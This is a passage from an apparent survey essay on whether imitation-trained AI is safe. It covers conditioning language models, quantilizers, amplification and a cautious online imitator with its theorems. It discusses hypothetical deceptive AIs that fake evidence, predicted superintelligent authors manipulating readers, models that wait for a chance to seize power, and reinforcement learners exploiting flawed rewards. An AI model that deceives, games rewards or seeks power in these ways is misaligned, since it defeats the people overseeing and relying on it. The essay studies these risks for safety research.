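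Dai's argument about cost suggests that a good imitation may arrive too late to prevent someone else from building a dangerous AI, or that developers in a hurry may settle for a cheap imitation. It does not show that a good imitation is unsafe. His argument about target size bears more directly on safety, since a small target is easy to miss.

He also asked Cohen what an imitation would say about its childhood if nobody in the training data had ever talked about theirs. It might make up some memories, later find that they were inconsistent, and panic, as a person might. Cohen said he didn't know how it would make them up. He was less worried about the panic, because the question was what the real people would do. If they were well adjusted, he didn't think everyone would die, however strange things became for them.

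That answer describes the people, but Dai was also asking about the model. An imitation put in charge of other imitations would probably have strong evidence that it was an imitation too. No human has been in that position, so the training data cannot show how a person would respond. Dai said that Cohen seemed to assume that machine learning had already solved how to generalise to new situations. He was sceptical of the plan, but no more than of other approaches to AI safety, and thought it might be worth including among them.

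### Alien on some inputs

An imitation that generalises imperfectly may still be safe. Joe Carlsmith argues for something close to this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect today's methods to produce AIs with a messy set of alien drives that will eventually lead to disaster. Carlsmith mainly discusses AIs that follow instructions, but his reasoning also applies to imitations.

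He accepts that such systems may well be alien, in the sense that they behave strangely on some inputs. But for a catastrophe to happen, the strange behaviour has to take the form of seeking power, and it has to occur on inputs that the system actually receives and that give it an opportunity to do great harm.

Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers. Adversarial examples show that classifiers don't recognise things as we do, yet they are often reliable enough on new pictures, including pictures unlike their training data. He likens picking out the actions that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions to picking out the pictures that contain a cat. If a network can learn to recognise cats well enough to handle unfamiliar ones, he thinks it can probably learn to pick out suitable actions well enough to handle unfamiliar choices, provided that the training data is accurate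 and the model isn't deceiving its developers.

He admits that he is no expert on the evidence about classifiers, and that an AI that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than a classifier. A classifier that gets 999 pictures in 1,000 right is excellent, but an AI that was equally reliable when it had chances to seize power would be expected to fail about once in every thousand chances.

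Carlsmith also considers an AI that avoids dishonesty and another that avoids "dis-schmonesty", where schmonesty differs slightly from honesty but matches it throughout training. The second AI need not be dangerous, because the two concepts may also agree in all the new cases that matter. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about far-fetched examples, and we would still trust either of them in most unusual situations. An imitation could have a slightly wrong version of the pharmacist's scruple about morphine and still refuse every customer she would refuse.

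An honest person uses honesty as a filter, ruling out dishonest actions and choosing among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible. Carlsmith expects a slightly wrong concept to do less damage when a system uses it this way than when the system maximises it, just as it is easier to recognise an unfamiliar cat than to produce the most catlike image possible. He says people have argued that slightly wrong values become worthless when an AI optimises hard for them, but he has not seen a comparable argument that a slightly wrong filter would allow a catastrophe.

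A system that searches hard may still find harmful plans that pass its filters. If lying is ruled out, for example, a planner with a long-term goal may find a harmful plan that involves no lies. At a talk in December 2025, an audience member raised a similar problem, saying that a search against an image classifier would quickly find its mistakes. Carlsmith agreed that intense search was a reason to be scared about generalisation, but he hoped it would affect filters less than targets. In his essay, he had already called it "extremely dangerous" to rely on alien drives to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power.

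### What learned functions do on new inputs

The comparison with classifiers is only as strong as the evidence that networks generalise as their developers want. Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) sets out some of that evidence. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and AI researchers jokingly use the name for whatever lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner. In the dialogue, Doomimir, a pessimist, compares a language model to an alien actress who can play a drunk while sober. Simplicia, an optimist, answers that for safety it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk, so long as she stays in character.

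Simplicia's first example is clock arithmetic, in which 8 plus 7 makes 3 on a twelve-hour dial. Researchers trained small networks on some of the possible sums, using a prime number in place of twelve, and the networks then answered the rest correctly. One kind of network had learned to arrange the numbers in a circle and add them using trigonometry, much like counting round a clock face. Many other functions fit the training sums equally well, but training found the intended one.

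She then turns to messier problems. Two programs that represent English words as lists of numbers, built separately and trained on different text, produce lists that look unrelated. But describing each word by its similarity to a shared set of reference words makes the two systems look extremely alike, which suggests that the language itself determines most of the structure. Networks can also learn to read handwritten digits when the training set has twenty random labels for every correct one. If the noise is spread evenly over the ten digits, the right label appears three times in 21 and each wrong label twice, a small difference that is enough for the network to learn the right label.

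Doomimir accepts the arithmetic but says goodness is not a problem with one consistent solution. He expects a learned version of it to have irregularities that a powerful optimiser would find. He also asks whether Simplicia could have predicted particular failures. For example, a game-playing program trained on levels where the coin is always at the right end may learn to run right and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Simplicia replies that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixes this. Doomimir's point is that someone has to think of moving the coin before the failure occurs, and with a powerful AI there may be no second attempt.

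Simplicia's examples undermine the claim that training data can never determine behaviour beyond itself. They are weaker evidence about strange questions, because the new sums came from the same table as the training sums and the test digits were ordinary. The network tolerates bad labels only while the right label is the most common one. If the pharmacist's record contains a consistent mistake about one drug, more data of the same kind will teach the imitation the mistake. None of the three experiments included a search for inputs on which the network fails.

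### Using an imitation and optimising on top of one

In another paper, Cohen and colleagues, including Hutter, argue that developers cannot reliably keep a reinforcement learner safe by penalising it for departing from an imitation. The two papers are about different systems, so this argument is not a retreat from the claim that imitations are safe.

Cohen and Hutter defend a model trained only to imitate. A customer who asks the imitation of the pharmacist for morphine once has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it. Suppose developers train a second model to earn high customer ratings, with a penalty for departing from the imitation. If customers who get morphine give top marks, the second model may agree to provide it every time. That moves it only about ten bits from the imitation, and a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty.

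The same thing can happen with far less likely behaviour. A Bayesian imitator never fully rules out odd hypotheses about the person, such as one with a billionth of the weight of the true hypothesis. Someone who only samples the imitator's answers will almost certainly never see that hypothesis's effects. A reinforcement learner can produce the behaviour the hypothesis predicts while incurring a penalty of about 30 bits, and training will favour that behaviour if it earns enough reward. Cohen and colleagues write that the optimiser can "seize on esoteric possibilities" that the imitator is not confident enough to exclude, and they prove a theorem about how little the penalty may prevent.

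So Cohen can consistently trust an imitation and distrust an optimiser built on top of it. But the leading assistants have had reinforcement learning after their imitation training, so Cohen's reassurance doesn't cover them. Even a pure imitation can fall outside it without further training if users do the selecting. The wholesaler who chooses among a thousand wordings is applying about ten bits of optimisation to a model that has none of its own.

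## The view that imitations are safe only for limited questions

A single ambitious question can require as much optimisation as the wholesaler's thousand wordings. John Wentworth has a favourable view of imitating alignment researchers, but for this reason he thinks an imitation can improve humanity's prospects only by a limited amount, and that trying to get more from it becomes dangerous.

### An essay from 2050

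Wentworth considers a model that simply predicts text well, setting aside the worry that training might produce one with its own goals. Ideally, researchers would copy their minds into a computer and work there for decades in a stable, quiet environment. People usually propose the easier option of training a language model on existing writing and asking it for a Wentworth essay dated 2050.

If Wentworth spends the next few decades repeating himself, the model can easily produce the essay, but nobody will learn anything from it. A useful essay would contain new ideas, so the model must generalise well beyond existing writing. If it generalises too well, however, it may correctly predict that AI will take over the world before 2050. The most likely author of an essay under Wentworth's name would then be a superhuman AI pretending to be him, and the essay would presumably try to influence its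 readers to help the takeover. The model therefore has to generalise far enough to produce new ideas, but not so far that it predicts a takeover. Wentworth does not know how wide that range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

The copied researchers would not have this problem, because no AI takes over in their simulated world. A prompt can't move a language model into such a world, because it only supplies the beginning of a text, and the model predicts what would follow in the world its internals represent. Changing that world would mean altering those internals, which Wentworth thought researchers could do for simple facts but not yet for anything as complicated as a future without an AI takeover.

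He measures the difficulty in bits. If the model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, then picking out the futures in which humanity survives takes log₂ 32, or 5, bits of optimisation. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 20. An imitation can help when humanity needs only a few bits, but the more it needs, the more likely it is that a text from the future was written by an AI that has already taken over.

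Editing the model's internals would not entirely solve this. Suppose users could restrict the model's predictions to futures without a takeover. If a takeover was almost certain, the remaining futures would mostly be bizarre ones in which a nuclear war or an asteroid had destroyed civilisation, or aliens had intervened. These are very unlikely, but so are all the other futures without a takeover, and few would have researchers working peacefully. Users who needed 20 bits would have to describe the world they wanted in great detail.

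### Predicting a text and imitating its author

Hubinger and colleagues arrive at similar limits by asking what a language model predicts. They find it implausible that large models simulate only the author of a text. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts writing well must also model those surroundings and how text reaches its training data. The model then uses a prompt as evidence about what kind of world would contain that text, and predicts what comes next in that world.

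On strange questions, predicting a person's records gives different results from imitating the person. If a pharmacy's records show that forty customers received morphine without a prescription in one afternoon, a perfect imitation of the pharmacist would refuse the forty-first, but a good predictor of the records would infer that a thief is probably using her login and predict the thief's next entry.

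The inference also depends on what information the model already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine telling a model that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with data showing that he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

In a test with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote that there is no single solution, as most articles with that title would. When the title presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The new title selected for documents that claim to solve the problem, which are much more common than documents that solve it. Another version, writing about the future of AI, ended its article by crediting "an AI writer". OpenAI's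 later training of the model may have encouraged that line, but it is also a reasonable guess about who writes such articles.

As AI improves, it becomes more reasonable for a model to predict that exceptional work came from an AI. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a machine. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for research so good that its most likely author is a powerful AI trying to manipulate the reader. A model's imitation of this AI could be dangerous even if the model is less clever than the AI. They compare the model to a human researcher who sincerely tries to do whatever a malign superintelligence would do. That researcher's advice would be unsafe to follow, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

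### When the author is probably a machine

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.00001 to a certain researcher publishing a full solution to the alignment problem within a year. It gives a probability of 0.0001 to an AI posing as that researcher and publishing such a text. Both events are very unlikely, but the prompt tells the model that the text exists, so one of them must have happened. The probability that the author is an AI is

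0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.91.

If users instead ask for a modest advance that the researcher has a 0.01 probability of publishing, and the figure for the AI stays the same, the probability that the author is an AI falls to about 1%.

The 0.0001 figure for the AI might well stay the same. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) assumes a hidden AI that anticipates what users will ask for and arranges events to match. Such an AI would almost certainly produce the requested text, so the figure is the probability the model assigns to the AI's existence. If the text would appear naturally with probability x, asking for it multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 1/x. When x is 0.00001, starting odds of 1 to 10,000 become 10 to 1. The post warns that if users ask for scenarios that are too unlikely, "the model may start to disbelieve" that they came about naturally.

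Users might try to get round this by describing a world in which dangerous AI is less likely. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt about a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. Such a war would make anyone less likely to build a dangerous AI later. But the prompt cannot rule out a dangerous AI that already exists and can fake any evidence the prompt describes, so the probability the model assigns to such an AI limits how improbable a safe prompt can be. Users may also misjudge how improbable the model considers a prompt. A model that understands international politics well might consider nuclear war far less likely than its users do, and so find the prompt more suspicious than they expect.

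Other people doubt that improbable worlds are mostly the work of machines. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) deliberately proposed an extremely improbable world in which humanity bans research into more capable machine learning in the year 2000 and spends 2% of its income on alignment for two thousand years. Researchers then publish a textbook with the solution, and the model generates its contents. One commenter feared that the likeliest explanation for such a history would be a deceptive AI that had taken over and was faking the history to fool anyone who might simulate it. The reply was to ask why a model trained on an enormous record of human behaviour would assign that a higher probability than humans doing something odd. The answer depends on the probabilities such a model would assign, and nobody had yet built one. Jermyn acknowledged that the plan relied heavily on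 the model staying accurate whatever people asked it to assume.

The 1/x calculation also holds only for conditions that a hidden AI would try to bring about. A commenter on Wentworth's argument pointed out that a condition can be very unlikely without requiring much optimisation. For example, a prompt might list the weather on 20 days, each as likely to be wet as dry. Any particular list has a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits, but it describes ordinary weather and leaves the model close to its training distribution. A hidden AI with no goals about the weather would not make that list more likely, so the list doesn't change the odds that such an AI exists.

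The commenter suggested using this freedom, for example by specifying rain in districts where low turnout would help elect politicians who favour strict regulation of AI. The model would then describe a safer world without needing to produce a brilliant idea. But if the rain always falls where it helps, the model may treat this pattern as evidence that someone is controlling the weather. The suggestion works only if the listed conditions make a dangerous AI less likely faster than they make the whole story hard to believe.

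### Asking about the near future

Despite his doubts, Wentworth said that if models with human-level general intelligence were about to appear and nobody could delay their release, he would ask them for alignment research dated in the future. He would start with dates in the near future and read the output before trying later ones, because it might contain warnings or a better plan. He did not think this very likely to work, but he knew of no better immediate plan.

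The advice assumes that for the next few months or years a human is still the most likely author of good research, and that people can safely read the result. Hubinger and colleagues plan instead for a case in which merely looking at text from a predicted malign superintelligence is always fatal. Reading the text to check it would then be too late, and the only protection would be to ask questions that such an AI is unlikely to answer.

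Choosing a closer date does not help if the request is just as ambitious, because a human is even less likely to solve the whole alignment problem by next month than by 2050. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for no more than the model can do, since a more ambitious prompt adds risk without improving the work. Users could try increasingly improbable prompts, measure the quality of each answer, and stop when it no longer rises. Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. But they think it cannot safely provide anything beyond the reach of every conceivable human society, because the model would then be sure to predict an AI's work.

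Progress in small steps is slow, but asking for different parts of a solution in parallel can speed it up. Suppose a solution has two independent parts, humans have a 1% chance of finding each, and the model assigns a probability of 1% to a hidden AI. The formula in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives a single prompt for both parts only about a 1% chance of returning human work. Separate prompts have about a 50% chance each, so if the runs are independent, the chance that both return human work is about 25%.

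But the risk grows with the number of runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of returning text from a malign AI, users should expect such text about once every hundred runs, and an HCH tree may need a billion. Users also cannot simply feed one answer into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is less believable than the same research after a year, and each further step makes it even less believable. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this rules out most schemes for dividing thought among copies of a predictive model.

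Another commenter on Wentworth's argument was more hopeful about a loop in which a simulated researcher keeps waking up on the same morning, with written notes of all the previous work but no memory of it. The date hardly moves, so few future AIs have a chance to intervene, and the model could occasionally check its predictions with the real researcher. But the loop does little about the notes. Thirty years of brilliant work appearing overnight is evidence that would lead a good predictor to raise the probability that an AI produced it.

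Whether to accept such risks depends on what else people could do. In the 91% example, a human still wrote the text 9% of the time. That is a poor choice if some other plan has a 20% chance of success, but a good one if the alternative is to wait for a one-in-100,000 event. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* proposes the rule that users should never ask for a scenario whose natural probability is below the odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds that the best alternative succeeds. If those odds are 1 to 10,000 and 1 to 4, the limit is one in 40,000. The post adds that anyone who went near the limit would need extraordinary confidence in their forecasts.

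### Questions short enough to check

Christiano's amplification proposal instead limits how much of a question each copy may see. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. An attack could be a misleading philosophical argument, a threat or some human counterpart of an adversarial image. Christiano hoped that a group of copies could break any question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on an individual copy, so that no copy would ever see an attack.

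Saunders (2018) calls this low-bandwidth oversight in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. In the high-bandwidth version, a person receives the whole task and has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of it as possible. This version is easier to build and makes better use of human common sense, but one corrupted copy can pass the attack on to other copies, and a larger tree is more likely to contain a corrupted copy.

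According to Saunders, Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10^30 would probably be unsafe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^8 two-word phrases, so a copy of the pharmacist might receive "aspirin, child" but not the letter from the child's doctor.

People could check a set of that size completely. A thousand people, each checking one input a minute, would finish in about 210 eight-hour days. Every possible question would then be in the training data, so none would be off-distribution. Saunders notes that a table of the person's answers could replace the person. Anyone who doubts that a tree of such tables could solve a problem should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could solve it.

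The method assumes that people can divide hard problems into very small pieces and that even the simplest attack is too large to fit in one. It also loses much of what made the person worth imitating. A translator relies on a feel for the whole sentence that nobody can fully turn into rules, and the pharmacist may sense that a letter is forged without being able to explain why. Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that rather than learning to reason from humans.

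Christiano was more optimistic, at least about recognising what is in a picture. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge who cannot see the picture. One debater might argue that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then support that by claiming that two lines meet at an angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. If so, this task can be done in small pieces, although the process is nothing like human sight.

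A system can go wrong even if each of its pieces is safe. Saunders gives the example of a system that has to work out what a user wants it to do. It might first ask what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but together they lead to an action optimised for an approximate model of the user, which is a familiar way for AI to go wrong. A worker who sees two words at a time could not notice this, so Yudkowsky's complaint about a bureaucracy in which nobody understands what the machine is doing fully applies here.

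### Letting people decide how to generalise

No one can check every question when the questions are photographs or long documents. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, describes a proposal, developed with Christiano at OpenAI, for handling unfamiliar material without relying on a network to generalise to it on its own.

In her example, people know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have one set of photographs with the breeds marked, in which every husky stands on snow. They want labels for a second set, in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It might equally learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the first set perfectly, but a person would find the second rule absurd.

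The method uses that human judgement to choose between the rules. It searches for a set of written instructions, z, for labelling the photographs. One model imitates people's judgement of how plausible a set of instructions is. Another imitates their judgement of how likely a label y is for a photograph x, given the instructions. The search looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

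where P stands for the people's judgements and the sum runs over the labelled photographs. This is Bayes' rule with human common sense as the prior. If the two rules fit the photographs equally well and people find the first a thousand times more plausible, it wins by about 10 bits. People then follow the winning instructions to label a sample of the second set, and developers train a final model on those labels. That model has seen huskies on grass, so it meets nothing new when it labels the rest.

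Under this method, the models imitate people only on material like their training data, and people decide how to generalise from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. The method assumes that the models can imitate people well given plenty of suitable examples, and that people can understand instructions containing whatever a network could have learned. The second assumption is much harder to satisfy. A text containing everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that anyone could write useful instructions about how proteins fold. People might need amplification just to read such instructions.

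She considers replacing some of the text with a neural network that has notes attached to its parts. A note might label a snow detector a husky detector, and the network would do just as well on the first set of photographs. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector was responding without any sign of ears, a tail or fur.

The search is another weak point because it looks for instructions that an imitation of human judgement rates highly. This makes z an optimised question, and the highest-rated text might exploit a flaw in the imitation. The plan is to keep collecting human judgements and retraining the models as the search proceeds, which is close to Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky about squiggles. Barnes calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

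### Choosing among the better answers

A quantilizer limits how strongly a system selects among an imitation's answers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which came from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a pharmacy chain wants profitable restocking plans, a system that searches for the most profitable one might arrive at fraud. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 instead ranks by expected profit the plans the imitation would produce and picks one at random from the top 1%, weighted by how likely the imitation was to produce each one.

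Let D(a) be the probability that the imitation produces plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The plans in the top share have a total probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1 again, the quantilizer divides each by q. Every plan in the top share therefore has Q(a) = D(a)/q, and every other plan has Q(a) = 0. If a plan straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts. So for every plan,

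Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any harm the plan does, measured so that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the imitation chose by itself, so at most 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This limit holds however badly the developers chose the ranking, and even if they don't know what the harm is. A KL penalty on a learner built on an imitation doesn't put this kind of cap on each separate act.

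The bound depends on the imitation's probabilities, though, not the person's. Suppose the pharmacist would commit a certain fraud with probability 10^-9, but the imitation would commit it with probability 10^-4. With q = 0.01, the bound for the quantilizer is 10^-4/0.01, or 10^-2. Using the pharmacist's probability instead would give 10^-7, which understates the possible risk by a factor of 100,000. As with the morphine requests, training would barely penalise the difference between the imitation's probability and the pharmacist's.

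Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines another condition. He divides the value of an action into a reward that the designers wrote down and a hidden part that they left out. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the value by at most k on average in the demonstrations, then a quantilizer loses at most k/q to it, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can be very good as well as very bad, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, half of the pharmacist's plans might do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half 100 units of unmeasured harm. The average is zero, but the most profitable 1% could all come from the harmful half.

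Only plain imitation keeps a guarantee in that case. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, thought plain imitation was the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, because any action may have large and unpredictable effects later. Quantilizers would then suit only narrower tasks in which people do little unmeasured harm and doing slightly better than people is enough.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the aim was to move a hopping robot forward, but the reward was for leaning forward. In each task, a standard reinforcement learner got a high reward by exploiting the flaw but performed badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers did better than it did. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was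 a pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The tested quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the quantilizers in the theorems.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the bound loosens with each choice. A system that picks from the top tenth ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of choices 10^10 times as likely as under the imitation. Quantilizers are also difficult to build. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI says that how to train one is an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

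The obvious way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw many answers from the imitation and keep one of the best. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that this gains little for the number of answers it requires. Drawing 1/q answers gives about log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation, so a hundred answers give fewer than 7 bits, and the 20 bits in Wentworth's harder case would take about a million. With that many draws, some answers may come from a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human, and those could well rank highest. At q = 10^-6, the bound gives no protection against anything the imitation does at least once in a million times. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems with no human model, not safer than the imitation itself, and thought an unsafe imitation was a greater danger than the filtering.

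Prompting is a kind of filtering too. RyanCarey (2021) notes in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a language model answering a prompt can be seen as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write that prompt. If that probability is one in a trillion, the bound allows a harmful text to become up to a trillion times as likely as it was without the prompt. Such a prompt may still be harmless, as the list of wet and dry days shows, but the bound can't establish that.

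## The view that strange questions should go back to the real person

A quantilizer limits how far selection can raise the probability of a harmful act, but it starts from the imitation's probability, which may be far higher than the person's. Another approach is to keep that starting probability low by letting the imitation accept any question but hand it back to the real person when her past answers leave too much doubt about what she would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that works this way and proves limits on how much more likely a disaster can become when the imitator takes over from the person.

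Earlier theorems about imitation assumed a situation that restarts, so the imitator could learn from a failure and try again. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for situations that don't restart. Their example is an imitation of a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client after a bad email. Their imitator therefore has no separate training period. It begins by asking the person it imitates about nearly everything and gradually takes over.

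### From a list of models to a decision

The imitator starts with a list of models of the person. Each model m gives a probability m(a|h) to every action a the person might take after a history h, which is everything that has happened so far. Each model also has a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. One way to set the weights is to treat each model as a computer program and halve its weight for each extra bit of length.

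Whenever the person chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to her choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It doesn't update the weights after actions it chose itself, because those are not evidence about her.

Next, the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps only the leading ones. The model in nth place stays in the set if

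w_n ≥ α (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n),

where α is a small number that the developers choose. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α = 0.1, only the first two stay, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98. With α = 0.01, all four stay.

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The remaining probability, θ, is the chance that the imitator asks the person to choose instead.

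Suppose the pharmacist can either fill a prescription as written (x) or ring the doctor first (y), and two models remain in the set.

| | Fill it (x) | Ring the doctor (y) | Ask the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Second model | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Imitator | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the first model is right, the pharmacist would ring the doctor 10% of the time. The imitator rings unaided 10% of the time, and she does so in a tenth of the 70% of cases that come back to her, which makes 17% in all. So the imitator and the pharmacist together do not behave exactly as she would alone. But they can't stray far in a single step. If the true model is in the set, the minimum for any action is no higher than her own probability p(a), so the action's total probability is at most

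p(a) + θ p(a) ≤ 2p(a).

The imitator can be at most twice as likely as the real person to take any action, and it never takes one that she never would. Ordinary imitation training left a one-in-a-thousand chance of handing over morphine without a prescription. Under this approach, if even one model in the set gives her no chance of agreeing, the imitator's chance of agreeing is also zero.

The rule also distinguishes randomness in the person's choices from uncertainty about how the person chooses, which a single probability can't do. Suppose the pharmacist picks between two identical brands of paracetamol at random. If every model gives each brand a probability of 0.5, the imitator picks one and never asks. If one of two models gives the brands 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average for each brand is still 0.5, but the imitator asks 80% of the time.

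### What the theorems guarantee

All of this relies on the true model staying in the set. Cohen and colleagues prove that if its starting weight is w, it stays there for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. This is because the reciprocal of the true model's weight does not rise on average when the person answers, whatever the situation. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. If the true model starts with a millionth of the weight and α is a billionth, the chance of losing it is at most one in a thousand.

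A second theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If |A| is the number of possible actions and θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The left-hand side is the expected sum of the cubed probabilities over an endless run. Because this sum is finite, the imitator must eventually ask only rarely, though it never has to stop. For example, if θ_t fell as 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and about 20,000 times in the first hundred million, by which point it would be asking only once in 10,000 steps.

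Rare questions also keep the whole course of events close to what the person would have produced. At each step, the probability of an action rises by a factor of at most 1 + θ_t, and these factors multiply. The total effect is modest if θ_t falls quickly enough. Apart from corrections that are tiny when α is far below w, the result over t steps is

KL(imitator‖person) ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3).

Divided by t, this goes to zero. It is also the direction of KL divergence that ordinary imitation training leaves uncontrolled.

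The last theorem concerns disasters. Let B be a bad event within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the person had acted throughout. The probability that B happens under the imitator while the true model is in the set is at most

t²s / [log(t²s/27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3)s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

The added term α/w allows for the true model dropping out. The bound falls to zero as p does, but very slowly. Once p is small, cutting the bound to an eighth requires roughly squaring p, for example from one in a million to one in a trillion.

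Cohen and colleagues bound the probability of events because earlier guarantees assumed a limit on how bad an outcome could be. They argue that people already keep the chance of devastating events below 1%, so a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. If a person would never take an action, there may be an extremely good reason.

The results about events also assume that an action has the same effect no matter who chose it. This assumption fails if a customer tries tricks only when a machine is at the counter, or if a pharmacist answers differently because she has been away from it for a month.

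### A travel agency with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency. When one of the agency's three clients wants a restaurant, an employee decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and feature, her probability of saying yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of her, including the true one.

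A client leaves once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. Someone who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one restaurant without one, so some mistakes can't be undone.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Clients want a restaurant in three-eighths of the steps on average, so the employee handled about 4% of their requests.

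After 1,000 steps of one run, the model with the most weight assigned a probability of 2/9 to a particular combination of features for the second client. Other models in the set assigned it probabilities from 1/9 to 4/9. The imitator therefore chose that combination on its own with the lowest of these probabilities, 1/9, and left more of the decisions to the employee.

This result is far better than the theorems guarantee. If the models started with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10^50 here, but the sum it is meant to limit could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. The theorem therefore rules out nothing at this scale. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's steep dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. The theorems show that such an imitator is possible, but they don't give a usable estimate of its risk or of how often it would have to ask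 the person.

The simulation is also an easy test. The same three clients come back throughout, the employee's tastes never change, and no one asks anything like the question about prime numbers.

### Models that wait for an opportunity

A harder case is a hypothetical model that behaves like the pharmacist only until she could safely seize power. Her record never counts against this model, so it might permanently keep a billionth of the weight given to the true model.

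With α = 10⁻¹⁴, this model stays in the set alongside the true one. When the opportunity comes, their predictions differ, and the minimum probability for seizing power is zero. If no other action takes up the remaining probability, the imitator asks the pharmacist. The imitator would be just as safe if the dangerous model had more weight than the true one, as long as the true one remained in the set. This is the best argument for the design, because developers don't have to find the dangerous model or know what would trigger it.

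This protection requires asking the person questions. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a long run of them, so that the true model has gained weight before the imitator acts alone. This works well if a large share of the models make bad predictions early on. They also describe a bad case, in which many models agree with the truth except at one step, and that step is different for each model. Each answer then eliminates only one model. If there are a billion such models, the pharmacist may have to handle a great many of those steps herself.

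### If the person is not on the list

The theorems assume that one of the models matches the person exactly. Suppose one of the travel agency's clients wanted vegetarian dishes half the time, which none of the models allows. Each answer from the employee would double the odds in favour of either 1/3 or 2/3, at random. After about 2,200 answers on average, chance alone would make one value more than 10^14 times as likely as the other, and the less likely one would drop out of the set. The imitator would then stop asking about that preference and keep getting it wrong.

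In this example, the error leads to a few unwanted vegetarian meals. If the models on the list shared an error about when a pharmacist would break the law, the result could be much worse, and the imitator would get no warning because the models would agree. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computational model will match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator stays safe if the closest model on the list rarely causes a disaster, but they leave that to later research.

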